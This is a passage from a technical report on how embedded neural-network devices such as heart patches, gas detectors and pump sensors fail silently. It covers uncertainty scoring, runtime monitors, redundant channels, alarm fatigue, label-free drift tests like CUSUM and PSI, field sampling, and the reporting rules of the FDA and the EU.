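| Method | Detecting accuracy drops (digits / speech) | Telling right from wrong answers (digits / speech / pictures) |
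|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.90 / 0.84 |
| QUTE | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.87 / 0.91 / 0.86 |
| TCUQ | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.92 / 0.87 |
| SNAP-UQ | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.94 / 0.87 |

All three methods beat plain confidence, but the differences among them are too small to guide a choice. The TCUQ and SNAP-UQ papers report 36 AUROC scores for plain confidence and five older methods, and all 36 match those in the QUTE paper to the second decimal. But the SNAP-UQ paper reports 99% accuracy on clean digits, where QUTE's plain network had an F1 score of 0.91. The comparison scores therefore probably come from the QUTE paper, not from new runs on the networks used to test TCUQ and SNAP-UQ.

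The hardware figures need similar care. The TCUQ paper gives its speed advantage over the older early-exit method on the larger chip as 43% and 29% in one passage and as 27% in another. SNAP-UQ appears smaller and faster than the plain speech network it extends, at 118 versus 140 kilobytes and 113 versus 170 milliseconds on a small chip. Adding parts to a network cannot make it smaller or faster, but the plain version contained extra code and the researchers compiled the two differently. A maker should build both versions with the same settings and measure them on its own chip.

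The test signals are an even greater limitation. The researchers mostly used software to add noise, blur, fog or echo to standard pictures and speech recordings. None of the three papers tests a loose electrode, a coated gas sensor or a worn bearing. SNAP-UQ also had a median detection delay of 24 readings on digits and 41 on speech. With ten-second ECG windows, 24 readings take four minutes, but a pump sensor that analyses one window an hour would need a day.

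The closest medical trial, *UR2M* (Jia, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), tested a fourth method, in which a network is trained to output two amounts of evidence, α for an event and β against it. The probability of an event is α / (α + β) and the uncertainty is 2 / (α + β). Evidence of 30 for and 10 against gives a probability of 75% with an uncertainty of 0.05, while 3 for and 1 against gives the same probability with an uncertainty of 0.5. On a microcontroller, one run took as little as 83 milliseconds, compared with 717 for an ensemble of five networks, and used 49 kilobytes of working memory instead of 75.

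The uncertainty estimates were similar in quality to the ensemble's. But the ECG data came from a single 20-hour recording, with 500 heartbeats for testing, so the ECG results provide little evidence about other patients. The journal version, *A cascade framework for on-device uncertainty-aware event detection on microcontrollers* (Jia, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), adds a fourth data set from wearables.

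### What to do when a check fails

The mildest response is to take another reading. This works for a heart patch, where movement may spoil one ten-second window and not the next. Oloko-Oba and colleagues recommend it when the network's score suggests an event but the signal is poor. Repeating is too slow for a camera that guards a press, because a worker's hand keeps moving during the second reading.

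The device can also withhold its answer, which avoids a wrong answer but leaves any event during the gap unreported. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a rejected ECG with an unfamiliar disease still needs a diagnosis. The maker must therefore count events during these gaps as misses. If a wrist monitor cannot analyse 20% of the wearing time and detects 97% of episodes in the rest, it detects about 78% overall, assuming episodes are equally common in both.

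A conventional rule can take over when the network's uncertainty is high. The gas detector closes the valve if the raw reading exceeds a fixed concentration, and the patch uses a simple timing rule for pauses. But these rules are useless if the sensor they share with the network has failed.

If the sensor is at fault, the device should raise a technical alarm to signal that it can't currently do its job. This alarm should look or sound different from the alarm for an event, and it should reach a person who can fix the problem. For example, an alarm for a loose electrode should go to the wearer, who can press it down, rather than to the cardiologist. A patch that has lost its radio link needs a built-in light or sound.

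The last response is to go to a safe state, such as stopping the press. Some equipment has no such state. Switching off a heart monitor does not protect the patient, and stopping a cooling pump may cause the accident the sensor was meant to prevent. The best such a device can do is fall back on a simpler function and raise an alarm.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the network's inputs and outputs against written rules while the device is working. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, a framework for building these monitors. Engineers write each rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how signals change over time, such as "whenever a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds". A tool turns the rule into program code. If the network's output breaks the rule, the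 monitor triggers a safe stop, a switch to a backup, or reduced operation, such as driving more slowly.

Yang and Wang tested FAME in a driving simulator with a standard object-recognition network. The safety requirement was that the network detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 ordinary runs, FAME's monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network violated the requirement 31 times without any error message, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, glare made the network miss a pedestrian for 12 images in a row, and the monitor detected that a person it had been tracking had disappeared.

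The test included only 31 failures, so the true detection rate could be anywhere between 79% and 99%. The true rate of false alarms in ordinary runs could be as high as 3.6%. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers defined a failure as a violation of the same requirement that the monitor was built to check.

In the two missed cases, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose an extra rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. But a device in use would need another sensor to identify real pedestrians before it could apply this rule.

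The monitor used less than 0.1% of the network's computing time and under a megabyte of memory. A microcontroller has less memory than that, but simple rules need very little. To check that 90% of the last 30 images meet a condition, a device stores only 30 yes-or-no values, which fit into four bytes. Yang and Wang also suggest rules for medical imaging and industrial robots, such as keeping a robot arm's path out of protected zones, but have not tested them.

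### Two channels and shared causes

A second channel can catch what the first one misses. Suppose a camera and a light curtain guard a press, either can stop it, and each misses 2% of hands. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hand in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of cases.

Their misses are seldom fully independent. A power dip can disable both, and so can a technician who sets both up for the wrong danger zone. Engineers call the share of failures with a common cause β. If m is each channel's miss rate, the combined miss rate is approximately

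β × m + ((1 − β) × m)²

With β = 10% this is 0.002 + 0.018² = 0.0023, or about 0.23%, nearly six times the figure for independent channels. Most of it comes from the shared causes, so a third channel subject to those causes would reduce it only to about 0.20%. Keeping two channels and cutting β to 2% would reduce it to 0.08%.

IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating β from factors such as separate wiring and different technologies, which gives values between 1 and 10% for sensors. Those values are for hardware, and β may be far higher for two networks trained on the same recordings. At β = 50%, the second network only halves the miss rate, to 1%. A fixed rule on a different type of sensor is usually a better second channel than another network.

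### The cost of caution

Every check and extra channel also causes false alarms. If either of two channels can stop the press, the plant gets the false stops from both.

When most alarms are false, hospital staff respond more slowly, turn down the volume or switch alarms off, which is known as alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded all the alarms from bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Reviewers checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and found 89% false. About 31% of all alarms were technical, from causes such as loose electrodes. A maker that adds a technical alarm for every bad window may therefore make the real alarms harder to notice. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals,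 counted 98 reports of alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death.

A short delay prevents many needless technical alarms. If a patch waits until the signal has been bad for two minutes before alerting the wearer, an electrode that recovers after 20 seconds triggers no alarm. However, the patch can also go up to two minutes without a usable signal before anyone knows. That may be acceptable when monitoring occasional palpitations, but not for a gas detector in a confined space.

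Factory workers bypass guards that get in their way, for example by taping over a sensor or wedging a switch. A 2006 survey by the German accident insurers' federation HVBG estimated that about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines were bypassed at least some of the time. Workers also do this to save time or reach a part more easily, so the survey does not show how often they do it because of needless stops.

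Even so, the effect can outweigh any improvement in detection. Suppose the camera and light curtain together miss 0.23% of hands, but stop the press so often that one plant in ten switches them off. Across all plants, the average miss rate is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0023 = 0.102

or about 10%, more than 40 times the figure the maker measured. A less sensitive system that misses 1% of hands, but that every plant leaves switched on, would protect workers ten times better.

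## Detecting drift without labelled data

Each reading can pass the device's checks while the readings as a whole slowly change, so the device or its maker has to compare many readings over time to detect drift. Because correct answers are rarely available in the field, most methods rely on the readings and on what the network calculates from them.

### What no label-free test can detect

Suppose a network on a pump sensor sorts vibration readings into smooth and rough, and raises an alarm for each rough one. The plant then fits a new type of bearing, which often runs roughly when healthy and smoothly when worn. The table shows 1,000 readings from each type of bearing.

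| | Old bearings | New bearings |
|---|---|---|
| Rough readings (alarms) | 100 | 100 |
| Smooth readings | 900 | 900 |
| Rough readings from a worn bearing | 90 | 45 |
| Smooth readings from a worn bearing | 9 | 54 |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 45% |

The network now detects half as many worn bearings and raises 55 false alarms instead of 10. But the mix of readings has not changed, so their average, the network's scores and the values inside its layers are the same as before. Any test that uses only these quantities gives the same result for both types of bearing.

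*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this in an experiment. When only the link between inputs and correct answers changed, every label-free measure changed by exactly zero. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which concerns models that rank shares, proves that no monitor that combines only the model's own error predictions beats chance in this situation. Neither paper studied embedded devices, but the argument holds for any kind of data.

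In practice, a new bearing would probably also change the vibration a little, and a label-free test could detect that change, but the maker cannot count on it.

The opposite problem is a harmless input change. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) explains why the same drift can badly degrade one network and hardly affect another. The effect depends on how steeply the network's score changes in the direction of the drift. Suppose the score is 3a + 0.1b, where a is the vibration at the bearing's fault frequency and b is the temperature. If a drifts by one unit, the score changes by 3, but the same drift in b changes it by only 0.1. Landers proposes a monitor that multiplies the squared speed of the drift by the squared steepness, which gives 9 for a and 0.01 for b. The theory assumes that the relationship between readings and correct answers stays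 fixed, so the monitor would not detect the problem with the new bearings.

### What a small device can track

A microcontroller can update most of the useful statistics with each reading and then discard the reading.

| What the device tracks | Memory | Harmful change that affects it | Harmless change that affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread of a signal | 12 bytes | The glue under a vibration sensor loosens | The pump runs at a new speed |
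| Number of times the network gives each answer | 4 bytes per answer | A weak ECG signal hides arrhythmias | A new drug prevents arrhythmias |
| Average confidence | 4 bytes | Electrical noise obscures the heartbeat | The wearer has an unusual but readable ECG |
| Average values in a layer with 32 outputs | 128 bytes | Interference from a new motor | Any unfamiliar pattern that the network handles well |

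Counting alarms takes little memory, but it is slow to detect a problem when alarms are rare. If a pump sensor normally raises two alarms a year, the plant would have to go 18 months without one before it could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. False alarms can show a change sooner when they are frequent. If a patch normally raises 8.6 false alarms a day and the alarms are independent, the chance of a day without any is only about 1 in 5,000, so such a day would be a strong sign that something had changed.

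The average confidence has the weakness of the single scores it summarises, which can stay high on bad input.

### A cumulative-sum test step by step

Factories have long used control charts to detect when a machine starts to make parts slightly off size. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a control chart that adds up small deviations. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a lecture, traces it to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. With each reading x, the device updates a single number, S:

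S = max(0, S + x − mean − k)

The mean is the average of normal readings. The allowance k pulls S back towards zero while readings are normal. The device raises a drift alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The best k is half the shift the maker wants to detect.

Suppose a gas detector's daily reading in clean air averages 20 units with a standard deviation of 2. The maker sets k at half a standard deviation, or 1 unit, and the limit at five standard deviations, or 10 units.

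| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 20.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 20.4 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 21.6 | 24.2 | 22.6 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 10.6 |

On day 1 the sum is 0 + 20.6 − 20 − 1 = −0.4, which the formula replaces with 0. On day 3 it is 0 + 22.8 − 20 − 1 = 1.8. The alarm comes on day 9, although no reading was more than 2.1 standard deviations above normal. A rule that flagged single readings beyond three standard deviations would not have raised an alarm. The sum was last zero on day 2, which suggests that the drift began on day 3.

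This sum detects only rises. To detect falls, the device needs a second sum, S = max(0, S + mean − x − k). The two sums, the mean, k and the limit take up 20 bytes. Neither sum detects a silicone-coated bead, because a coated detector reads normally in clean air.

Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) also use statistics from control charts in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*. They report that their method detected drift better than earlier ones when computing power was limited. They work for American Express and did not design the method for sensors.

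### False alarms across many devices

In tables from the software company SAS, a one-sided test of this kind, with k at half a standard deviation and a limit of five, gives a false alarm about every 931 readings. One device with one reading a day would therefore raise a false alarm about every two and a half years, but a maker with 10,000 such devices in use would get about eleven a day (10,000 / 931). Testing for falls as well doubles the number of false alarms. If two devices a day really start to drift, about 85% of the one-sided test's alarms would still be false.

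The maker can raise the limit. Bourazas gives an approximation for the average number of readings until an alarm:

N ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), with b = h + 1.166

k and h are in standard deviations. If the average has shifted, the formula uses k minus the size of the shift. For one false alarm a month across all 10,000 devices, the maker needs N = 300,000 and therefore a limit h of about 10.75.

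| Change in the average | Readings until alarm, limit 5 | Readings until alarm, limit 10.75 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 931 | 300,000 |
| 1 standard deviation | 10 | 22 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 38 | 142 |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 142 | about 3,000 |

The higher limit suits large shifts, because it removes more than 99% of the false alarms and only doubles the detection delay. But for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the delay grows from under five months to more than eight years. Pooling readings from many devices can reveal such small shifts sooner, but the devices must be connected.

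These figures assume that the readings are independent. Bourazas shows that a test meant to give a false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38 if neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5. Daily readings are often correlated, for instance because the temperature in a plant changes slowly. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors.

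### Tests that compare windows of data

A CUSUM for the average can miss a change in the shape of the data. If half of a sensor's readings rise and the other half fall by the same amount, the average stays the same. To detect this, software can compare a window of recent readings with a reference window from the time of release. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, for example, finds the largest gap between the two windows' cumulative distributions. Two windows of 200 16-bit readings take up 800 bytes. A layer with 32 outputs needs 25.6 kilobytes for a pair of windows per output, while 32 two-sided CUSUMs need 640 bytes.

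The population stability index (PSI) takes less memory because it only counts how many readings fall into each of, say, ten bins. With e as a bin's share of the reference data and a as its share of the recent data, it is

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

and by convention a value above 0.2 counts as drift. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records that did not drift at all. With 50 records a day, PSI gave an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on about 12 days, and with 200 on 1.6. The KS test gave an alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at all of these sizes. Chance alone explains the problem with PSI. With ten bins and n readings, its average without any drift is about 9/n, which is 0.18 for 50 readings, just below the threshold, and 0.045 for 200. Singh's results come from table data rather than sensor signals, but this calculation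 applies to both. A gas detector that stores one clean-air reading a day would need more than six months to collect 200.

*A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning* (Yamada and Matsutani, 2022) describes a way to detect drift without storing windows of data. The program keeps the average position of the training data for each class and a running average of recent data, and raises an alarm when the two are too far apart. On vibration data from cooling fans, it used 69 kilobytes of memory, while two window methods used 619 and 1,933. Only the new method fitted on a Raspberry Pi Pico, which has 264 kilobytes. Measuring the distance took 11 milliseconds per sample, compared with 149 for the network's prediction.

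The detection delay depended on how many samples the program averaged before each decision. After a sudden change, the delay was 53 samples with the shortest setting and 160 with the longest. After a gradual change, it was between 157 and 257 samples. The longest setting missed a change that lasted 50 samples. On a second data set, of computer network traffic, the method needed at least 843 samples, while the window methods needed 296.

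The fan experiment had only 120 normal samples before the change, far too few to measure a false-alarm rate. More importantly, the "drift" was a fan with a damaged blade, which a machine monitor should report as a fault. The program responds to drift by retraining the network on the new data, so the network would learn to treat the damage as normal.

### Baselines that follow the drift

Many devices automatically update their baseline for normal readings so that warm weather or a changed load does not set off alarms. But the baseline can also adapt to a slowly developing fault and hide it.

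Zewail, Ehab and colleagues (2026), in *On-Edge Acoustic Continual Anomaly Detection*, built a sound monitor for machines on two microcontroller boards. A network turns each second of sound into 32 numbers, and the device measures how far these are from a stored baseline. A distance above 0.7 counts as abnormal, and three abnormal seconds in a row cause an alarm. In its learning mode, the device updates the baseline after every second that it classifies as normal:

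new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × current reading

If the sound drifts steadily by d per second, the distance between reading and baseline settles at 10 × d. Unless noise triggers an alarm, the device therefore never flags a drift slower than 0.07 per second. At 0.001 per second, the measured distance stays at 0.01, while the baseline moves by 3.6 in an hour, five times the alarm threshold. With a fixed baseline, the device would have flagged the same drift after about 12 minutes.

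The monitor classified 79 to 95% of recordings correctly, depending on the machine and the board. But the test used 182 ten-second recordings played through a laptop's loudspeakers, so it could not show the effects of months of wear. The device also loses its baseline at every restart and builds a new one from 30 readings. Under the published formula, the last five readings determine 97% of the new baseline. If the machine is already worn at restart, the device stores the worn sound as normal.

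A simple safeguard is to keep a second baseline that never changes, which takes 128 bytes of flash. The device raises an alarm when the adjustable baseline has moved too far from this fixed one. To set the alarm threshold, the maker needs recordings of healthy machines in all seasons and under all normal loads.

### Results on ageing sensors

The best-known data on sensor ageing come from a laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, which exposed 16 metal-oxide gas sensors to six gases between 2008 and 2011. The 13,910 measurements are divided chronologically into ten batches. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, trained a 6-kilobyte network on the first batch. It identified 92.6% of gases correctly in that batch but only 38.7% on average in the nine later ones, compared with about 17% for guessing. The software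 had already subtracted each sensor's median within each batch, so correcting the baseline was not enough.

Kim and colleagues then tried to adapt the network to each later batch. Using the network's own confident answers as labels did not help, and the average was 37.5%. With correct labels for a fifth of each new batch, the average was 47.9%. In a separate test, a network trained on all earlier batches reached 89.0% on the next one without any adaptation. Regular measurements with known gases therefore helped far more than labels taken from the network's own answers.

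*Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) reports 85 to 89% on the same data after training on nine batches and testing on the remaining one. This setup is less realistic because the training data for most test batches include measurements taken after the test batch.

*Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* (Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch, 2025) presents a newer data set of 700 recordings from 62 sensors over 12 months. In *LDAC-Net* (2026), four ordinary networks correctly identified 43 to 59% of the samples from the raw signals, and a network designed to resist drift identified 70.6%. These arrays must tell gases apart, which is harder than detecting one known gas, so a single-gas detector may lose less accuracy as it ages. All of these results come from laboratory benchmarks, not fielded devices.

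*Breath-Dx* (2026), a benchmark for detecting disease from breath samples, takes its training and test data from different weeks because random splits hide drift. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa et al., 2026) surveys about 70 works on learning on small devices. Among the works that deal with continuing drift, the only real-world application was calibrating motion and pressure sensors. The works on ECG and muscle signals mostly adapt the model once, to a new wearer. There is therefore little basis for estimating how quickly a drift test would detect an ageing electrode or optical sensor, or how often it would give a false alarm.

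### How well drift alarms predict lost accuracy

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compared drift alarms with actual errors in a network that processes radio signals. The researchers set each monitor to a 5% false alarm rate under normal conditions. A monitor of the network's internal values flagged 59% of windows from an unfamiliar environment where the error had hardly changed. A monitor of the inputs flagged 43% of windows from another harmless environment but only 13% from one where the network performed much worse.

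A third monitor estimated the network's error instead of measuring how unfamiliar the data were. With its estimates averaged over five windows, it detected 96% of the degraded cases and gave a false alarm in 8% of the harmless ones. Averaging made the two drift monitors worse, raising their false alarm rates in harmless conditions to 60% and 53%. These results come from radio signals, which differ from heartbeats, but drift monitors could give similar false alarms on a pump that runs at a new speed.

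In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. One compared 22 inputs at every step, and because it made so many comparisons, it gave occasional alarms even before the drift began.

Choosing a threshold that eliminates false alarms can also make a test miss real drift. In *What Changed?* (2026), the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of the CUSUM, reached zero false alarms only at a threshold where it missed every drift in one set of simulated data. Unlike the label-free monitors, this test needs labelled data, because it tracks the model's errors.

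Some newer methods try to flag only harmful changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one, D3M, which builds on methods that track how often several plausible models disagree. Suppose five models fit the training data equally well and agree on 98% of windows at release. If they later agree on only 85%, the training data leave the answer unsettled for more of the new windows. Disagreement is more closely related to accuracy than a plain comparison of distributions is, and D3M does not need the training data on the device. But it would miss the change on the pump with new bearings, because the models would agree exactly as often as before.

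A drift alarm is a good reason to check a device, but it is weak evidence that the device has failed, and the absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that the device works.

### Checks against a known answer

To get around the limit, someone has to give the device an input with a known correct answer, or find out the correct answer afterwards.

| Check | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
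| Test gas at the detector | Sensor, electronics, network and, if the tester follows it through, the alarm path | Gas mixtures unlike the test gas |
| Simulated heartbeat fed into the amplifier | Electronics, filters and network | Dried-out electrodes, new types of patient |
| Reference sensor next to the device | Drift in the device's sensor | Faults that affect both sensors, a changed link between readings and correct answers |
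| Review by a clinician, or opening the bearing | The network's answer, including a changed link | Events outside the sample |

A gas test is more informative if the technician records the reading, not just "pass". Suppose a detector alarms at a reading of 20 and should read 50 on the test gas. If the sensor has lost 30% of its response, it reads 35 and passes, but a leak has to reach a concentration of 20 / 0.7, or about 29, before the alarm sounds. Recorded readings let the plant track this decline and recalibrate in time. The plant can also run a CUSUM on them, because the gas is the same each time.

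Known gases also make statistical tests for drift fairer. *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) removes the effect of the known gas and its concentration from the San Diego data before testing for drift, so that what remains reflects the sensor rather than what it was exposed to. The test is "anytime-valid", so a technician can add one result a month and retest each time without raising the overall chance of a false alarm above the chosen level.

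A reference sensor works best if technicians have recently calibrated it, since a disagreement between the two sensors does not show which has drifted. Pavan and colleagues describe a pressure sensor that corrects itself from occasional reference measurements. Oloko-Oba and colleagues cite a study that compared a wrist monitor with a 14-day ECG patch in 15-minute intervals. Many of the wrist monitor's intervals were unusable, and its results changed sharply depending on how the researchers counted them. A maker that repeats such a comparison with a few wearers each year should therefore report the unusable time as well as the errors.

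To find missed events, clinicians have to review windows in which the device raised no alert, as well as the alerts. If one in 1,000 of those windows contains an arrhythmia, they need a random sample of about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reviewing that sample at five seconds per window takes a little over four hours. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) concludes that checks against labels suit periodic audits better than real-time monitoring.

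### How long a silent failure can last

If a technician tests a device at intervals of T, any failure that the test reveals can last no longer than T plus the repair time. Such a failure goes undetected for T/2 on average, which is why that term appears in the formula for the probability of failure on demand. For the gas detector in the earlier calculation, testing monthly instead of yearly lowers the hardware's contribution from 0.0044 to about 0.0004.

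This limit applies only to a complete failure. If drift has reduced the detector's sensitivity from 99% to 80%, it still passes a single test with gas 80% of the time. The chance that it fails at least one of n independent tests is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

which reaches 95% after 14 tests, or more than a year of monthly tests. Ten releases at each visit would raise the chance of detection to 89% per visit, provided they differ in concentration and gas mixture. A failure limited to a mixture that technicians never use can last for the detector's whole life.

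With the higher limit, a CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation in the daily clean-air reading after 22 days on average, much sooner than an annual test. Detection can take longer, however, and some failures do not shift the reading at all. The maker should therefore set the test interval for the failures that label-free tests cannot detect, even if the device also runs a CUSUM.

For a heart patch, drift can go undetected for the wear period plus the time it takes to return and read the patch. For a pump with new bearings, it can go undetected until a technician opens one. If the plant does that every two years, the network may give wrong answers for up to two years. The plant can cut this to a few weeks by opening some bearings soon after any change of parts, when the link between the sensor signal and the bearing's condition is most likely to have changed.

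## Monitoring devices in the field

A device can compare its current data only with its own history, but a maker with thousands of devices in use can compare them with one another and have experts check a sample of the devices' recordings.

### Comparing devices with one another

Suppose the patch's maker has shipped 5,000 patches from each of two production batches. In batch A, 5% of patches report atrial fibrillation, and in batch B 3.5% do. A patch that reports none doesn't look faulty on its own, because most wearers have no atrial fibrillation. But if both batches worked equally well on similar patients, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 comparisons. The maker might suspect a weaker adhesive in batch B.

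Before it does so, it should check where the patches went.

| Patches that reported atrial fibrillation | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital cardiology departments | 200 of 2,500 (8%) | 100 of 1,250 (8%) |
| General practices | 50 of 2,500 (2%) | 75 of 3,750 (2%) |
| All | 250 of 5,000 (5%) | 175 of 5,000 (3.5%) |

The two batches perform identically in each setting. Batch B went mostly to general practices, where fewer patients have the condition. A bad adhesive would have lowered the rate in both rows.

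The maker can compare firmware versions, sites and patient groups in the same way if its records link each device to them. However, testing many small groups produces false alarms. Ten batches, five firmware versions and four age groups make 200 combinations, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about ten of them even if every patch worked.

Comparing devices with one another does not reveal a fault they all share. Every Zio AT patch had the same transmission limits, so no batch would have stood out. To find a shared fault, the maker has to compare the devices with their own past performance or with a source of correct answers.

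Connected devices can also send a short daily status message with the number of windows analysed, the number rejected for poor signal and the number of alarms. These counts fit into a few bytes. If the message does not arrive, the server can flag a possible failure for someone to check.

### Finding the events that devices missed

Many makers already review alarms, since a technician or a doctor looks at each one anyway. These reviews show how many alarms are false but give almost no information about missed events. Suppose the patches analyse a million windows, 10,000 of which contain an arrhythmia, and the network has a specificity of 99.9%. At a sensitivity of 98%, it raises 9,800 true alarms and 990 false ones, so 90.8% of the alarms are real. If sensitivity falls to 95%, it raises 9,500 true alarms and still 990 false ones, so 90.6% are real. The network now misses 500 arrhythmias instead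 of 200, but the reviewers see almost the same share of real alarms. The total number of alarms falls by 3%, which could equally happen if the patients were slightly healthier.

To measure sensitivity, the maker needs real events that someone found without relying on the network's alarms. If there are n such events and the network misses each with probability p, the chance that it misses at least c of them is

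1 − Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = c − 1

The maker picks c so that a healthy network (p = 0.02) reaches it at most 5% of the time. The last column of the table shows how often the check then detects a drop in sensitivity to 95%.

| Real events labelled | Investigate at this many misses | False alarm if sensitivity is still 98% | Detection if it has fallen to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
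| 50 | 4 | 1.8% | 24% |
| 200 | 8 | 4.9% | 79% |
| 300 | 11 | 4.1% | 89% |

About 200 independent events are enough for a reasonable check, but 50 are too few. Several events from one patient count for less than the same number from different patients.

Missed events are hard to find. In the example, the 200 missed arrhythmias are spread over 989,210 quiet windows, about one in 4,900. Experts who label a random sample of 20,000 quiet windows would find about four misses at 98% sensitivity and ten at 95%, so the threshold of eight works here too. The labeling takes 28 hours at five seconds a window. The maker then scales the result up to all quiet windows. Ten misses in the sample correspond to about 495 in total, and with 9,500 confirmed alarms the sensitivity is 9,500 / (9,500 + 495), or 95%.

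Labelling errors matter a great deal at such low rates. An expert who wrongly sees an arrhythmia in one in every 1,000 quiet windows would report 20 misses that never happened, far more than the four real ones. A second expert should therefore check every suspected miss.

The maker can save time by having experts review windows that scored just below the alarm threshold. If the highest-scoring 5% of windows without an alarm contain 80% of the misses, reviewing 1,250 windows from that 5% finds about four misses and takes the experts under two hours. This works only while missed events score close to the threshold. If a change in the signal makes the network score them far below it, the misses will fall in the other 95% of windows, so the maker still needs to include some windows chosen at random.

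Plants that use vibration sensors replace many bearings on a fixed schedule, and technicians can note whether each bearing they remove is worn. The device maker can then compare these notes with the network's output from the preceding weeks. This is cheaper than opening machines just to inspect the bearings, and it covers pumps for which the network never raised an alarm.

### Complaints, returned units and devices that rarely connect

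Complaints are a poor sample of failures. People complain about a patch that keeps beeping or a machine that keeps stopping, but they learn of a missed event only if something else reveals it. Doctors who find a piece of software useless may also ignore it without telling anyone, as *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes.

Returned units give better evidence, because the maker can apply a simulated heartbeat or test gas and compare the response with the one at release. Units returned because of a complaint show what can go wrong, but to learn how often it does, the maker has to call in units at random. By the same calculation as for test events, a random sample of 59 units has a 95% chance of including at least one with a fault that affects 5% of devices. If the fault affects 1% of devices, the same chance requires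 299 units.

A device without a radio has few monitoring options. One is a log that a technician reads at each service visit. A gas detector that stores 16 bytes a day, covering its clean-air reading, failed self-checks and alarms, fills less than 6 kilobytes a year. The log should include the firmware version and the checksum of the weights so that the maker can sort the results later.

A maker can also add a radio link and a reference sensor to a few ordinary devices in ordinary places, which then serve as sentinel units. If a fault affects 5% of devices, a group of 30 sentinel units has a 79% chance of including at least one with the fault. Sentinel units are good at revealing slow changes such as ageing, provided they are as old as the oldest devices in use. Their results can be misleading if the plants that agree to host them are the ones that maintain their equipment best.

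### What makers have to report

In the United States, device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if they happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five working days if they must act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals and importers also have reporting duties. The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the agency regulates AI-enabled devices as it does other devices.

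Since expanding its early alert programme, the FDA can warn the public about a potentially serious problem with a medical device before confirming that a recall is necessary (ECRI, *FDA expanded its early alert pilot communication program for medical devices*). Wearables sold as wellness products are outside this system. ECRI, a non-profit that tests medical devices, told Congress in April 2026 that many of these wearables measure blood pressure or glucose without FDA oversight or mandatory reporting (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Urges Congress to Strengthen Regulatory Transparency*).

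The EU's MDR gives makers 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if a patient has died and two for a serious threat to public health. They must also publish field safety notices when they correct a device already in use, and report any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. Makers of devices above class I have to write regular safety reports, every year for classes IIb and III. They could include the results of a sampling check in these reports, though the MDR doesn't prescribe one. Makers can report a rise in missed events as a trend only if someone has recorded the misses.

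### What adverse-event reports show

Babic and colleagues examined how well MAUDE works for devices with AI. They linked 823 FDA-cleared devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. They state that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their breakdown by product code does not support the 98% figure, because the four largest codes add up to 776 reports, or 82%. The reports are still concentrated, with a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor together accounting for 63%.

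No report gave the location of the event, 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional (compared with 43% for medical devices in general), and 32% lacked the date (compared with 22%). Without a location, nobody can tell whether a model fails more often at one hospital than at another.

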